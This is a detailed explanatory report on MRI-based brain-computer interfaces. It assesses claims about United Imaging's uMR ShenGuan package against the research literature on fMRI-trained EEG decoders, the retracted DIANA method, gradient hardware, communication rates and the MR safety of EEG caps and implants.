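Twelve able-bodied volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University moved their fingers, or imagined moving them, in nine EEG sessions outside the scanner. They then repeated the tasks in two sessions inside a 3 T scanner while wearing an MRI-compatible EEG cap. The researchers used the combined recordings to find weighted mixtures of electrode signals whose rhythms predicted the blood response by their strength, and applied those mixtures to the EEG from outside the scanner. They then used the fMRI patterns to represent how similar the brain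 activity for different fingers was, and trained a neural network to fit the EEG signals into that arrangement and correct the earlier guesses. The finished decoder took only EEG as input.

| Task | Guessing | EEG alone | EEG after training with fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one of two fingers | 50% | 66.9% | 74.5% |
| Moving one of three fingers | 33% | 44.8% | 56.6% |
| Imagining one of two fingers | 50% | 80.8% | 85.6% |
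| Imagining one of three fingers | 33% | 60.9% | 69.9% |

With three imagined fingers, using the fMRI data cut the decoder's errors by about 23%. The decoder was still wrong almost a third of the time, which is too often for a robotic hand holding a cup. Surprisingly, results were better for imagined movements than for real ones, perhaps because the decoder had six sessions of imagined movement to learn from and only three of real movement. The team always tested the decoder on later sessions than the ones it had learned from, as real use would require, but used recorded data. A stroke patient's brain may also represent fingers differently from a healthy volunteer's.

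The decoder also improved for people whose own fMRI data the researchers left out, so a new user might never need a scan. That would be good for patients but less obviously good for a company that wants to sell scanners for this purpose, because a few laboratories could collect the data for everyone. Zhang and colleagues used a Siemens scanner and a commercial MRI-compatible EEG system, so such work doesn't require a dedicated package like uMR ShenGuan, though one might save a laboratory some trouble.

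fMRI can also help with implants. Aflalo and colleagues (2015), in *Decoding Motor Imagery from the Posterior Parietal Cortex of a Tetraplegic Human*, scanned a paralysed man while he imagined reaching and grasping, and used the results to choose where to place two sets of electrodes. He later controlled a cursor and a robotic arm through them. Without a similar patient whose surgeon had worked without fMRI, it is hard to know how much the scan contributed.

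### What China's regulator would count as a BCI

The NMPA's June 2026 definition, which requires real-time decoding with interaction or closed-loop feedback, offers a way to sort these uses. The Chinese wording, which 钱 (2026) quotes in *脑机接口临床准入门槛提高，划清“消费”与“医疗”界限*, also requires the external device to be for assistance, diagnosis or treatment. According to Cisema's *China Releases First Regulatory Guidance for Brain-Computer Interface Medical Devices*, a consultancy's summary, the NMPA excludes products that only acquire signals or only stimulate. It also excludes products that measure the brain only as an auxiliary function and whose main purpose isn't to improve, repair or replace what the central nervous system does.

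A planning scan therefore doesn't count as a brain-computer interface, and neither does an ordinary diagnostic scan. Even if the planning scan uses fMRI to follow brain activity, the surgeon studies the map only later. The scanner and the planning software can still be other kinds of medical device.

A scan after treatment also fails to meet the NMPA's requirement for real-time decoding and feedback, although the makers count it as part of what Yu called a "closed-loop workflow". If a doctor scans a patient in March, changes the settings of her stimulator and scans her again in June, the measurement guides the treatment, but the loop takes three months and depends on the doctor's judgement.

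Live neurofeedback comes much closer. A patient with depression might watch a bar on a screen that rises with the activity of one brain region, and practise raising it. The system measures her brain activity, decodes it and shows her the result within seconds, for a medical purpose. It is unclear how many seconds of delay the NMPA would accept as real time. Iyer and colleagues call any analysis real-time if it can influence the experiment while the person is still in the scanner, which allows delays of minutes.

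A more serious difficulty is that the definition refers to neural signals generated by the central nervous system, while fMRI measures oxygen in the blood. A strict reading would exclude every interface based on fMRI, including the 2012 speller. It seems more sensible to accept the blood response as an indirect measure of neural activity, since the patient, the purpose and the feedback are the same as with EEG. But neither Cisema's summary of the rules nor China Briefing's mentions fMRI. A company with such a product could ask the NMPA for a ruling, as China Briefing recommends for devices that don't fit the existing categories.

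Whether a system that records EEG in the scanner counts as a brain-computer interface depends on what it does with the signal. Storing the signal to train a decoder, as Zhang and colleagues did, is one-way acquisition and doesn't count. A system would count if its software decoded the signal during the scan and used it to drive a stimulator on the patient's arm, but the EEG cap would then be the interface, and the scanner would only add a record of brain activity.

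Decoding EEG during a scan is also difficult. In *Effect of the Green/Blue Flicker Matrix for P300-Based Brain–Computer Interface* (2012), researchers recorded EEG and fMRI together while people used a BCI that relies on flickering symbols. Interference from the scanner's gradients remained so severe after cleaning that they analysed the EEG only afterwards. Methods have improved since then, and the review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* (2022) calls the combination well established as an imaging technique, but that doesn't mean the EEG can be cleaned well and quickly enough to control a device.

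Under the regulator's definition, live neurofeedback would therefore probably count as a BCI. EEG in the scanner would count only if its signal controlled something or gave the patient feedback during the session. Scans used to plan treatment and scans taken after it would not count. Most of the functions that the makers of uMR ShenGuan describe concretely are for planning treatment or recording signals, so the package could be useful for BCI work without meeting the regulator's definition of a BCI.

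### The objection that a scanner is too big

A scanner weighs several tonnes and stands in a shielded room, and the person inside has to lie still. *Real-time fMRI for brain-computer interfacing* (Sorger and Goebel, 2020) supports the method but lists its drawbacks as "nonportable, methodologically challenging, costly, and noisy". A stroke patient may have to train her hand for months, preferably at home, and someone who can't speak needs to be able to ask for water at any hour. No hospital could give either of them enough scanner time.

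The usual reply is that the scanner doesn't have to be there when the patient uses the interface. It can help engineers train a portable decoder, help a surgeon plan an implant and help a doctor check on progress a few times a year. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence for the training use, at least in healthy people. Iyer and colleagues note that tens of thousands of hospitals and universities have 3 T scanners, so access is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. But if the scanner is only used this way, the everyday interface will be something else, which fits poorly with the claim that MRI becomes the hub of the loop.

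Even one session of live decoding may be worth the trouble for patients who can't respond to anyone. Sorger told Scientific American that some people's skulls are too badly damaged for EEG. fMRI also covers the whole brain, so doctors can try several mental tasks to look for one the patient can still perform. If a man diagnosed as vegetative answers a few questions correctly, his doctors and family have reason to treat him differently, and engineers have reason to look for a device he can use outside the scanner.

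## What a scanner can read from the brain, and how fast

fMRI measures a slow blood response, so someone who answers a question by imagining a tennis match has to keep imagining it for many seconds. The makers of uMR ShenGuan nevertheless announced "millisecond-level" capture of neural activity. Whether that is plausible depends on what happens between a neuron firing and the image changing.

### From a firing neuron to a brighter image

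When a neuron fires, charged atoms rush through its membrane, and the voltage across it swings and recovers within a few milliseconds. The neuron then uses energy to pump the charged atoms back, and it gets most of that energy by burning glucose with oxygen from the nearest capillaries.

Active neurons and the cells that support them also release chemicals that relax the walls of small arteries. The arteries widen, and fresh blood arrives. Physiologists still debate why this blood brings so much more oxygen than the neurons use.

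Where oxygen-poor haemoglobin disturbs the magnetic field, hydrogen nuclei wobble at different speeds and fall out of step, so their combined signal fades faster. When fresh blood washes the oxygen-poor haemoglobin away, the signal lasts longer. The change in brightness is roughly

ΔS/S ≈ −TE × ΔR2*

Here S is the signal, TE is the time between the radio pulse and the measurement, and R2* is the rate at which the signal fades. If TE is 30 milliseconds, which is common at 3 T, and R2* drops by 0.5 per second, the signal rises by 0.03 × 0.5, or 1.5%. This rise is the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Breathing, heartbeat and small head movements can change the signal by as much, so most experiments prolong or repeat a task.

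After a brief event, such as a flash of light, the BOLD signal hardly changes for a second or two. It peaks after about five seconds, falls back over the next five to ten, and often dips below its starting level before it settles. The timing varies between people and between brain regions. After a stroke, the blood vessels may also be damaged, so a late or missing BOLD response doesn't prove that the neurons are inactive.

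If the stroke patient in Tianjin imagined making a fist twice, half a second apart, the two blood responses would merge into one slightly taller hump. Software given the usual shape of her response could estimate the total activity, but could not easily distinguish two quick attempts from one longer one.

### Taking images faster than the blood changes

A scanner can take images much more often than once every five seconds, which shows the blood response in finer detail but doesn't make it any faster. Cloos, Selingue and colleagues (2024), in *No observation of DIANA signals in rats at 7.0 and 17.2 Tesla*, imaged a slice of rat brain every 50 milliseconds while a light flashed in front of the animal's eye. The images still showed the familiar slow response, with an initial peak, a plateau and a dip after the light went off. The plateau also wavered at 0.1 to 0.3 cycles per second, or one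 wave every three to ten seconds.

Frequent images help software identify and remove the heartbeat signal. They can also show that the blood response begins slightly earlier in one region than in another, and researchers have used such differences to infer the order in which regions became active. Choi, Im and colleagues (2023) note in *No Replication of Direct Neuronal Activity-related (DIANA) fMRI in Anesthetized Mice* that this approach needs very strong magnets and a great deal of averaging, and may be beyond today's human scanners. It also relies on many repetitions of the same event, whereas a patient trying to move a cursor needs software that can recognise a single attempt.

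### What "millisecond-level" could mean

The makers made a more modest claim in October 2025. In 龚's account of the ShenGong-ShenGuan platform, Fan Qiuyun spoke of sub-second functional imaging and sub-millimetre diffusion imaging, which traces the movement of water through tissue. Sub-second functional imaging is believable, because 3 T research scanners have for years covered the whole brain in less than a second by recording several slices at once. But "sub-second" refers to the interval between images, and shortening that interval does not speed up the blood response the images record.

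In its report of the August 2026 launch, China Science Daily says the system captures "neural activity signals" at millisecond speed and measures brain structure with sub-millimetre precision. These could easily be the abilities of two different instruments. The most natural explanation is that the system records EEG during the scan, which would make the claim true of the scanner and EEG cap together. But the speed would come from the cap, which is just as fast without a scanner and gives a cleaner signal that way.

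The phrase might also be loose wording. A scanner that produces an image every 300 milliseconds could be called "millisecond-level" simply because the interval is conveniently measured in milliseconds. The 2025 and 2026 claims would then be the same, with the later one worded more impressively.

The third, much more ambitious possibility is for MRI to detect the electrical activity of neurons directly, without waiting for the blood to respond. The scanner itself could then follow the brain at millisecond speed. No launch text says that uMR ShenGuan does this, but for a few years a paper in a leading journal appeared to show that it was possible.

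### The dispute over direct imaging of neurons

Neurons that fire together produce tiny magnetic fields, which should slightly disturb the hydrogen nuclei around them. 覃 and 高 describe attempts to detect this disturbance without interference from blood. One team used a turtle's eyes and brain with the blood removed, and another used octopuses, which have no haemoglobin. Neither team detected the disturbance. A simulation based on the shape and firing of human neurons may explain why, since it predicted a change in signal strength of less than one part in a million.

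Toi, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *In vivo direct imaging of neuronal activity at high temporospatial resolution*, reported an effect more than a thousand times larger. They gave anaesthetised mice small electric shocks to the whisker pad in a 9.4 T animal scanner. The MRI signal rose by about 0.15% in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, about 12 milliseconds after the shock. A similar rise followed at about 25 milliseconds in the part of the cortex that handles touch. When the team activated the cortex directly with light, the order reversed. Both sequences agreed with electrode recordings. The team named the method DIANA, for direct imaging of neuronal activity.

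No scanner can record a complete image of this kind in five milliseconds, so the team assembled its images from many repetitions. An MRI image consists of many lines of raw data, and a scanner normally collects all the lines of one image before it starts the next. Physics World's *High-resolution MRI enables direct imaging of neuronal activity* explains that DIANA instead collected the same line repeatedly after one stimulus, and a different line after the next. In the mouse experiments, it collected a line every 5 milliseconds, 40 times after each shock. After 54 shocks, or 10.8 seconds, the software had enough lines to assemble 40 images that were 5 milliseconds apart. The team averaged 40 such runs, so one result required 2,160 shocks and more than seven minutes.

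The resulting film showed the average response to thousands of identical shocks. A patient who imagines making a fist does so a little differently each time, and at an unpredictable moment. Even a genuine DIANA signal would therefore have been poorly suited to live decoding, though good for studying circuits.

The method still caused considerable excitement. Noam Shemesh, who runs a laboratory at the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon, told The Transmitter (*Authors retract Science paper on controversial fMRI method*) that he "took my best student and ran to the basement" to try it. He saw the peak but soon realised that it was an artefact.

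Hodono, Rideaux and colleagues (2023) had similar trouble in *Initial experiences with Direct Imaging of Neuronal Activity (DIANA) in humans*. They tried five versions of the experiment on people, using flickering patterns and natural images. When they outlined small regions by hand, they saw signals that looked like brain activity. Closer analysis showed that the method was sensitive to head movement and to fresh blood flowing into the slice, either of which could be mistaken for a neural response.

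Choi and colleagues repeated the mouse experiment at 15.2 T. They averaged 1,050 runs from six mice, a total of 56,700 shocks, and the resulting signal was flat. The remaining noise was about 0.014% of the signal, so a peak of 0.15% would have been about eleven times the noise. Ordinary BOLD imaging before and after the test showed the usual activity, so the mice's brains were clearly responding.

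Choi and colleagues also found a false peak in one mouse. When they averaged 50 runs, a peak of 0.2% appeared 10 milliseconds after the shock, and a standard test put the probability of such a peak arising by chance at less than one in ten thousand. It faded when they averaged 100 runs. They could also produce a DIANA-like peak by discarding the runs that looked least like the expected response, and discarding 5 runs out of 50 was enough. They point out that the original paper doesn't report selecting data in this way, so their result shows how its peak could have arisen, but not that it did arise that way.

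An MIT group led by Alan Jasanoff traced the signal to the electrical pulse that synchronized the scanner with the stimulator. *A different interpretation of the DIANA fMRI signal* (2024) describes the group's experiments on rats, which reproduced the main findings of the original study but showed that neural activity was neither necessary nor sufficient for the signal. According to The Transmitter, the synchronizing pulse delayed data collection by 10 microseconds. DIANA depends on a rapid, perfectly regular train of radio pulses that holds the hydrogen nuclei in a steady state. A delay disturbs the nuclei, and the disturbance can appear in later images as a peak that seems to follow the stimulator's shock.

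The original paper had reported a larger signal, about 0.5%, for flashes of light, so Cloos and colleagues tested eleven rats with light at 7 T and 17.2 T. They found no peak, although they calculated that even a change of 0.1% would have been visible.

*Science* had attached an expression of concern to the paper in August 2023. Jang-Yeon Park, who led the original team at Sungkyunkwan University, defended the signal in 2024 and said further studies would vindicate it. Then his own group reported in a preprint, *Update on the reproduction and interpretation of DIANA fMRI*, that slow ripples in the supposedly steady signal could add up to peaks at particular places and times, and conceded that a neural interpretation might be premature. The authors retracted the 2022 paper around September 2025.

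Park's team still partly defends its finding, arguing that the sequence from thalamus to cortex is hard to put down to coincidence. *Retraction to rebound* (2025), a post on an MRI blog, makes the same point about the number of positive results. But an artefact could also produce these results without any coincidence, because one that the equipment creates at every shock is just as repeatable as a real response. The team's own preprint shows that such ripples can imitate the timing. Shella Keilholz, a biomedical engineer at Georgia Tech and Emory, told The Transmitter that the original sequence had convinced her, but that the newer data show changes all over the brain after a small touch, which ought to be "an alarm sign".

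As of late 2026, no independent laboratory appears to have confirmed the DIANA signal, and the paper remains retracted. The uMR 9.4T is suited to another attempt, but the Tianjin partners have not published one. If the company had solved this problem, it would probably have given it more than half a sentence in a press release. EEG is still by far the most likely source of the millisecond timing.

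### What a stronger magnet buys

覃 and 高 give the relation between the field B and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as

SNR ∝ B^α

The exponent α is about 1 in weak fields and can reach 1.65 or more above 3 T. With 1.65, a 5 T scanner would have 2.3 times the SNR of a 3 T one, and a 9.4 T scanner 6.6 times. The signal from each cube of tissue in an image is proportional to the cube's volume, so the cubes could shrink from 2 millimetres on a side at 3 T to about 1.5 at 5 T and about 1.1 at 9.4 T without making the image noisier.

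A hospital could instead use the gain to scan faster. Averaging repeated scans raises SNR by the square root of their number, so one scan with 2.3 times the SNR matches the average of about five scans at the original SNR. In practice fMRI gains less than this, because noise from breathing and heartbeat grows along with the signal. On the first human 7 T scanner, at the University of Minnesota, the measured SNR was at least 1.6 times that of a 4 T machine, while the formula with an exponent of 1.65 predicts 2.5 times.

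Stronger fields have drawbacks. The same radio pulse heats tissue in proportion to the square of the field, so heating is nearly three times as great at 5 T as at 3 T and almost ten times as great at 9.4 T. The radio waves also become shorter. In watery tissue they are about 26 centimetres long at 3 T, which is longer than a human brain, but only about 16 centimetres at 5 T and 8 at 9.4 T. Waves shorter than the head reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, leaving bright and dark patches in the image. Images also distort more near air and metal, which matters a lot for a system meant to work with BCI devices in place.

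### Whether the 9.4 T scanner can hold a person

The 30-centimetre bore of the uMR 9.4T limits it to animals. Even scanners built only for the human head have bores of 37 to 40 centimetres, to fit the head and the coil around it and leave some room for the shoulders.

The gradient figures Fudan University lists for its machine support the same conclusion. The gradient reaches 1,000 mT/m and can change at 10,000 tesla per metre per second, more than ten times the rate of the fastest human systems. Gradients that change this quickly would stimulate a person's nerves. United Imaging's *Pulseq on UIH MR*, a page for software developers, calls the model "research equipment" without saying whether it is for animals or people.

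The package still includes an animal scanner. The same page describes tools for writing a scanning program once and running it at 3 T, 5 T and 9.4 T with few changes, so a laboratory could test a method on rats before trying it on volunteers. But the sharpest images the package can produce will be of animals rather than patients.

### The strongest gradient on a human scanner

Gong (龚) called the October 2025 platform's gradient strength of 650 mT/m on a single axis a world record. A gradient's *slew rate* is how quickly the scanner can change it.

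Gradient strength matters most for diffusion imaging. A strong gradient labels water molecules by position so finely that even a tiny movement changes the signal, and water moves less freely inside a thin nerve fibre than outside it. Ramos-Llordén, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-high gradient connectomics and microstructure MRI scanner*, used this difference to estimate the size of cells and fibres to nearly a thousandth of a millimetre, though the points in their images were far larger. 龚 writes that the Chinese platform resolves "micron-level" features of both structure and function. The claim is believable for structure if it means an estimate of this kind, but it has no obvious basis for function, because blood vessels spread the BOLD response over a much wider area.

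Slew rate matters more than gradient strength for fast fMRI. The scanner reads an image line by line and reverses a gradient between lines. *Diff5T (2024)*, a collection of brain scans from United Imaging's 5 T uMR Jupiter, used an interval of 0.8 milliseconds between lines, so 100 lines take 80 milliseconds. Faster switching would shorten the readout and reduce distortion. The time a gradient needs to reach full strength is that strength divided by the slew rate. At 600 tesla per metre per second, reaching the record 650 mT/m takes about 1.1 milliseconds, which is longer than the interval between lines, so the record strength is of little use for reading out images quickly.

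The table compares the Chinese figures with those of other scanners.

| Scanner | Field | Strength (mT/m) | Slew rate (T/m/s) | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance hospital scanner | Usually 3 T | 80 | 200 | People |
| uMR Jupiter | 5 T | 120 | 200 | People |
| NexGen 7T | 7 T | 200 | 900 | People, head only |
| Connectome 1.0 | 3 T | 300 | 200 | People |
| Signa Magnus | 3 T | 300 | 750 | People, head only |
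| Connectome 2.0 | 3 T | 500 | 600 | People, head only |
| NeuroFrontier | Not stated in the abstract | 650 | 600 | People, head only |
| uMR 9.4T | 9.4 T | 1,000 | 10,000 | Animals |

Most hospital scanners reach gradient strengths of only 40 to 60 mT/m. Ramos-Llordén and colleagues give the figures for hospital scanners, the NexGen coil and both Connectomes, and AuntMinnie's *GE Healthcare readies Signa Magnus for neuro MRI* gives those for the Signa Magnus. The previous maximum in China seems to have been 300 mT/m, on a scanner that Fudan University's *Ultra-high gradient strength Connectom 3T MR scanner* (2018) called the first of its type in Asia.

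The Tianjin scanner very probably uses the NeuroFrontier design, which Wu, Kang and colleagues presented in *Developing an AI-empowered head-only ultra-high-performance gradient MRI system* (NeuroImage, February 2024), about twenty months before the platform opened. Both have a peak gradient strength of 650 mT/m, and the paper's author list includes a Jianmin Yuan, which is also the name of the United Imaging director who spoke for uMR ShenGuan at its launch. Two power amplifiers working in parallel supply NeuroFrontier's gradient system with up to 7 megawatts. The paper is the closest thing to a technical description of the Tianjin scanner, although it predates the project's name and doesn't cover the rest of the system.

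The claim of a record therefore holds up against these machines, with a lead of 30% over Connectome 2.0. In slew rate, NeuroFrontier only equals Connectome 2.0 and trails Signa Magnus and NexGen, so it has no obvious claim to be the fastest scanner for fMRI. A buyer also cannot infer from a peak on one axis what the machine can sustain. Connectome 2.0 reaches 500 mT/m in short pulses, but its coil can sustain only 175 mT/m on one axis, or 150 mT/m on all three, without overheating. 龚 gives no sustained figures for the Tianjin scanner.

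The human body also sets a limit, because a magnetic field that changes fast enough induces a voltage in tissue that makes nerves fire. People feel tingling or twitching, which becomes unpleasant and then painful as the stimulation increases, and stronger stimulation could in principle affect the heart. In the Connectome 2.0 team's simulations of a simple coil design, the threshold for nerve stimulation was 114 mT/m in the face and 384 mT/m in the torso. Adding a third layer of wire moved some of the stimulation from the face to the torso, which changed the thresholds to 180 mT/m in the face and 161 mT/m in the torso. The lowest threshold therefore rose by 41%. Tests on 29 volunteers confirmed that the finished coil had much higher thresholds than its predecessor.

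Nerve stimulation thresholds depend on how long the gradient takes to change, so a scanner can use its full gradient strength if it ramps up slowly enough, as in diffusion imaging. Fast fMRI changes gradients more quickly and can use less of that strength. In *Reassessment of peripheral nerve stimulation thresholds*, Feinberg, Ma and colleagues (2025) still count nerve stimulation as a limit on the detail and speed that more powerful gradients can add.

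The builders of Connectome 2.0 also chose 3 T deliberately. In diffusion imaging, a stronger field makes the signal fade faster, the radio waves less even, and the tissue hotter. A buyer would therefore not necessarily want the highest field and the strongest gradient in the same scanner, and they aren't promised together in the launch texts. A hospital that bought the package with a uMR Jupiter would get a gradient strength of 120 mT/m, less than a fifth of the platform's record.

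### How much a patient could say in a minute

BCI researchers often compare systems by the amount of information a user can send. The usual formula gives the bits per selection:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of options, and P is the probability that the system picks the right one. The first term is what a perfect system would deliver, and the other two subtract the information lost to errors. The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors spread evenly over the wrong ones.

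If a patient in a scanner answers yes or no every 30 seconds, and software reads 90% of the answers correctly, then N is 2 and P is 0.9. The first term is 1, the second is 0.9 × (−0.152) = −0.137, and the third is 0.1 × (−3.322) = −0.332. They add up to 0.53 bits per answer, or about 1 bit per minute.

The same formula gives rough rates for the experiments with the maze and the alphabet, and for two faster systems that don't use MRI.

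| System | Options | Accuracy | Time per selection | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no by fMRI (example) | 2 | 90% | 30 s | 1.1 |
| Maze by fMRI, 2004 | 4 | 92% | Almost 2 min | About 0.8 |
| Alphabet by fMRI, 2012 | 27 | 82% | 50 s | 3.9 |
| Flickering symbols by EEG, 2018 | 40 | 90% | 0.8 s | About 325 |
| Imagined handwriting by implant, 2021 | 31 | 94% | 0.7 s | About 390 |

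The fMRI speller did better than the maze mainly because each selection offered more options. The later version at 9.4 T took 110 seconds per letter, so with an alphabet of the same size it would send less than 3 bits per minute, even if every letter were correct.

The two fast systems are about a hundred times quicker than the fMRI speller, and implants that decode attempted speech have since gone further. But the EEG record came from healthy people who shifted their gaze from one flickering symbol to the next. Each symbol flickered at its own rhythm, which activity in the brain's visual areas matched, giving the software a strong signal. Imagined movements give EEG a much weaker signal. The EEG decoder that Zhang and colleagues trained with fMRI distinguished three imagined finger movements with 69.9% accuracy, or 0.40 bits per decision. If each decision took four seconds, the rate would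 be 6 bits per minute, similar to that of the fMRI speller.

Without the fMRI training, the same decoder reached 60.9%, or 0.23 bits per decision. The nine-percentage-point gain from the training meant about three-quarters more information from the same EEG cap. In that experiment, using the scanner to improve the EEG decoder did more for communication speed than replacing the cap with the scanner would have.

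Sometimes a patient needs accuracy more than speed. A doctor who asks an apparently unconscious man whether he is in pain would want to be more than 90% sure of the answer. If she asked five times and took the majority answer, the accuracy would rise to about 99%, provided the errors were independent, but the rate would fall to under 0.4 bits per minute. Each answer would take two and a half minutes, which is far too slow for a conversation but acceptable for a question that nobody has been able to ask him before.

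## Using electrodes, implants and stimulators inside a scanner

If uMR ShenGuan gets its millisecond timing from EEG, its wired cap has to work inside a scanner that emits radio pulses and rapidly switches magnetic fields. An implant or stimulator would face the same conditions. Calling such a device "compatible" with MRI can mean that the scanner doesn't injure the patient or damage the device, or that neither machine ruins the other's signal. A device may meet one of these demands and fail the other. For example, an implant that stops working during the scan can be safe but record nothing, and an EEG lead could in principle burn the scalp while delivering a clean signal.

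### What the safety labels mean

The FDA's *Testing and Labeling Medical Devices for Safety in the Magnetic Resonance (MR) Environment* (2023) recommends three labels. An *MR Safe* device poses no known hazard in any scanner, because it contains no metal and doesn't conduct electricity. Most plastics and glass qualify. An *MR Unsafe* device has to stay outside the scanner room. An *MR Conditional* device is safe under stated conditions, such as a particular field strength, a maximum slew rate and a limit on radio power. EEG caps, implants and stimulators all contain conductors, so they cannot be MR Safe.

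A device that is safe at 1.5 T may be unsafe in a stronger field, or even a weaker one, so the FDA wants manufacturers to assess each field strength separately, giving 0.25, 1.2, 1.5, 3 and 7 T as examples. Scanners of 5 T, like United Imaging's uMR Jupiter, are rare, and few implant makers are likely to have tested their products in one.

The FDA also advises against the term "MR Compatible", which it calls obsolete because people often misread it. The Chinese name of the uMR ShenGuan toolkit includes the equivalent term, 磁兼容. The FDA's advice doesn't bind a Chinese company, but United Imaging knows the newer terms, since one of its employees proofread the Chinese edition of a paper by BSI, the British standards body, on MR Conditional devices. The launch reports don't list the conditions under which the toolkit can be used safely in a scanner.

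### Heating at the tip of a wire

The most serious hazard is usually heating caused by the scanner's radio pulses. A long wire acts as an antenna, and the pulses drive a current along it. Insulation keeps most of the current in the wire until it reaches the bare metal contact at the end, where it flows into the tissue through an area of a few square millimetres. The tissue there can become much hotter than the rest of the head.

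How hot a lead gets depends on its length relative to the wavelength of the radio waves and on its route through the field, so moving it a few centimetres can change the heating. Carmichael, Thornton and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of localizing epilepsy monitoring intracranial electroencephalograph electrodes using MRI*, therefore tested implanted electrodes with the ends of their leads apart and with them touching, as they might after a fault.

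The FDA accepts a temperature rise of up to 2 °C without further justification. If a device heats brain tissue by more than that in 15 minutes, the manufacturer should work out a shorter scan and a cooling period.

EEG caps stayed well below this limit in recent tests. Sainz Martinez, Wirsich and colleagues (2025), in *An optimized framework for simultaneous EEG-fMRI at 7T*, tested two 64-channel caps on healthy volunteers and on a gel model of a head. The electrodes they measured warmed by no more than 0.05 °C per minute, or 0.4 °C over an eight-minute recording. The amplifiers warmed faster, by up to 0.37 °C per minute, probably because of the switching gradients. Longer cables between cap and amplifier reduced this to below 0.1 °C per minute.

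The cap's wires also weakened the radio field inside the head, and the scanner's calibration raised the transmitter voltage by about 10% to compensate. The scanner's estimate of the power absorbed by the head rose by 22–27% but remained within the normal limit. The cap's safety depends on the type of scan. When the researchers ran a scan that uses more power on the gel model, one cap's ribbon cable warmed by up to 0.24 °C per minute.

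*Safety and EEG data quality of concurrent high-density EEG and high-speed fMRI* reported that the temperature under some electrodes rose by up to 1 °C in half an hour at 3 T, though it often drifted as much when the scanner was idle. One volunteer felt local heating while the team was setting up the experiment.

Implanted electrodes leave a smaller safety margin. In *Safety of Simultaneous Scalp and Intracranial EEG and fMRI*, Hawsawi, Papadaki and colleagues (2025) scanned a model head at 1.5 T after implanting it with electrodes of the kind used to locate the source of epileptic seizures. A six-minute scan at high radio power heated one electrode contact by 2.8 °C. With the low-power scan used for fMRI, any heating around the implanted electrodes was too small to detect, and the added scalp electrodes warmed by at most 0.7 °C. These results don't apply at 3 T or 5 T, where the radio wavelength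 is shorter.

EEG caps have a good safety record. According to the review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, authorities in Europe and North America had received no reports of significant injuries. But the review warns that researchers can't always put a temperature probe at the hottest point or test every arrangement of the wires. The FDA knows of no standard heating test for devices that touch the outside of the patient's body, such as EEG electrodes.

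### Force, induced currents and malfunction

A scanner's magnet pulls hardest on metal near the entrance, where the field changes most steeply, and twists it hardest in the middle, where the field is strongest. A common cautious rule is that the pull on an implant should not exceed its weight. Designers can largely avoid the problem by choosing metals that are hardly magnetic.

Induced currents are harder to avoid. The switching gradients create a voltage between an implant's electrodes, which can make nearby neurons fire. The implant's circuits can also turn the rapid radio pulses into a slow voltage with the same effect. The gradients also drive circular currents in a flat piece of metal, such as a large skull plate, and these currents warm the metal and make it vibrate.

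The fields can also reset or damage the electronics, sometimes without any immediate sign. The FDA therefore recommends checking an active implant within 30 minutes of the test scan and examining it thoroughly within 14 days. In *Discussion on Magnetic Resonance Compatibility of Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Devices*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace the hazards of implanted BCIs mainly to metal electrodes and leads, which every such implant needs.

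### How the scanner swamps the EEG

An EEG lead, the reference lead and the head between them form a loop. When the magnetic field through the loop changes, it induces a voltage:

V = A × dB/dt

Here A is the area of the loop and dB/dt is how fast the field changes. With a slew rate of 200 tesla per metre per second, the field 10 centimetres from the centre of the scanner changes at 20 tesla per second. A loop of 10 cm² (0.001 m²) then picks up 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 volts, or 20 millivolts, which is 400 times an EEG signal of 50 microvolts. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower typical range of 5 to 20 microvolts.

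The amplifier filters out part of this voltage, and cap designers reduce it further by running the leads close together to make the loops smaller. Faster gradients, which are useful for fast imaging, induce a larger voltage and so make EEG harder to record. The Tianjin scanner probably uses the NeuroFrontier design, whose slew rate of 600 tesla per metre per second would induce 60 millivolts in the same loop.

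The interference can also overlap in frequency with the motor rhythms that weaken when a stroke patient imagines making a fist, which lie between 8 and 30 cycles per second. In the scans that Sainz Martinez and colleagues ran, the gradients repeated their pattern 20 times a second in one protocol and 12.5 times in the other.

The heartbeat causes a second kind of interference, even when the scanner isn't taking images. With each beat, the head rocks slightly, the scalp pulses and blood moves through the field. These movements induce voltages that grow with field strength. Razmara, Medani and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Simultaneous EEG-fMRI at 0.55 T*, measured 5.8 microvolts in two people at 0.55 T and compared it with published values of 15.3 microvolts at 1.5 T, 24.9 at 3 T and 51.5 at 7 T. The four values lie close to a straight line, which would put a 5 T scanner at about 38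 microvolts. Helium pumps, ventilation and lights can also add noise.

### Removing the interference

The standard way to remove gradient interference from the EEG is *template subtraction*. The EEG amplifier and the scanner share a clock, so software can identify when each repetition of the gradient pattern begins. It averages the recording over many repetitions to get a template of the interference, which is the same each time, while the brain's activity varies and mostly cancels out. The software then subtracts the template from each repetition.

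Some brain activity remains in the template. If the software averages 20 repetitions, random EEG of 50 microvolts shrinks by a factor of the square root of 20, to about 11 microvolts, and the subtraction adds that much noise to the result. Averaging more repetitions helps only if the patient keeps still. If a small movement changes the loop by 1%, the subtraction leaves 200 microvolts of a 20-millivolt artifact, which is four times the EEG.

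Software can follow slow movements by averaging only the repetitions closest in time. *An Approach to Simultaneous Acquisition of Real-Time MRI Video, EEG, and Surface EMG* (2026) centred this average on the repetition being cleaned, so it included later data. That works well for a stored recording, but a system that has to respond immediately can't wait for later data. *Brainwide hemodynamics predict EEG neural rhythms across sleep and wakefulness in humans* used the previous 20 images, which a live system could also do.

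Newer methods remove some of the interference that the template misses. After subtracting the template, *Brain network dynamics in the wake-sleep transition reorganize according to task engagement* also subtracted the four patterns that accounted for most of the variation between repetitions. To remove interference from the heartbeat, the study of sleep and wakefulness used extra sensors, either loops of carbon wire on the cap or electrodes insulated from the scalp. These pick up the effects of movement but no brain activity, so software can estimate how much of their signal is in each EEG channel and remove it.

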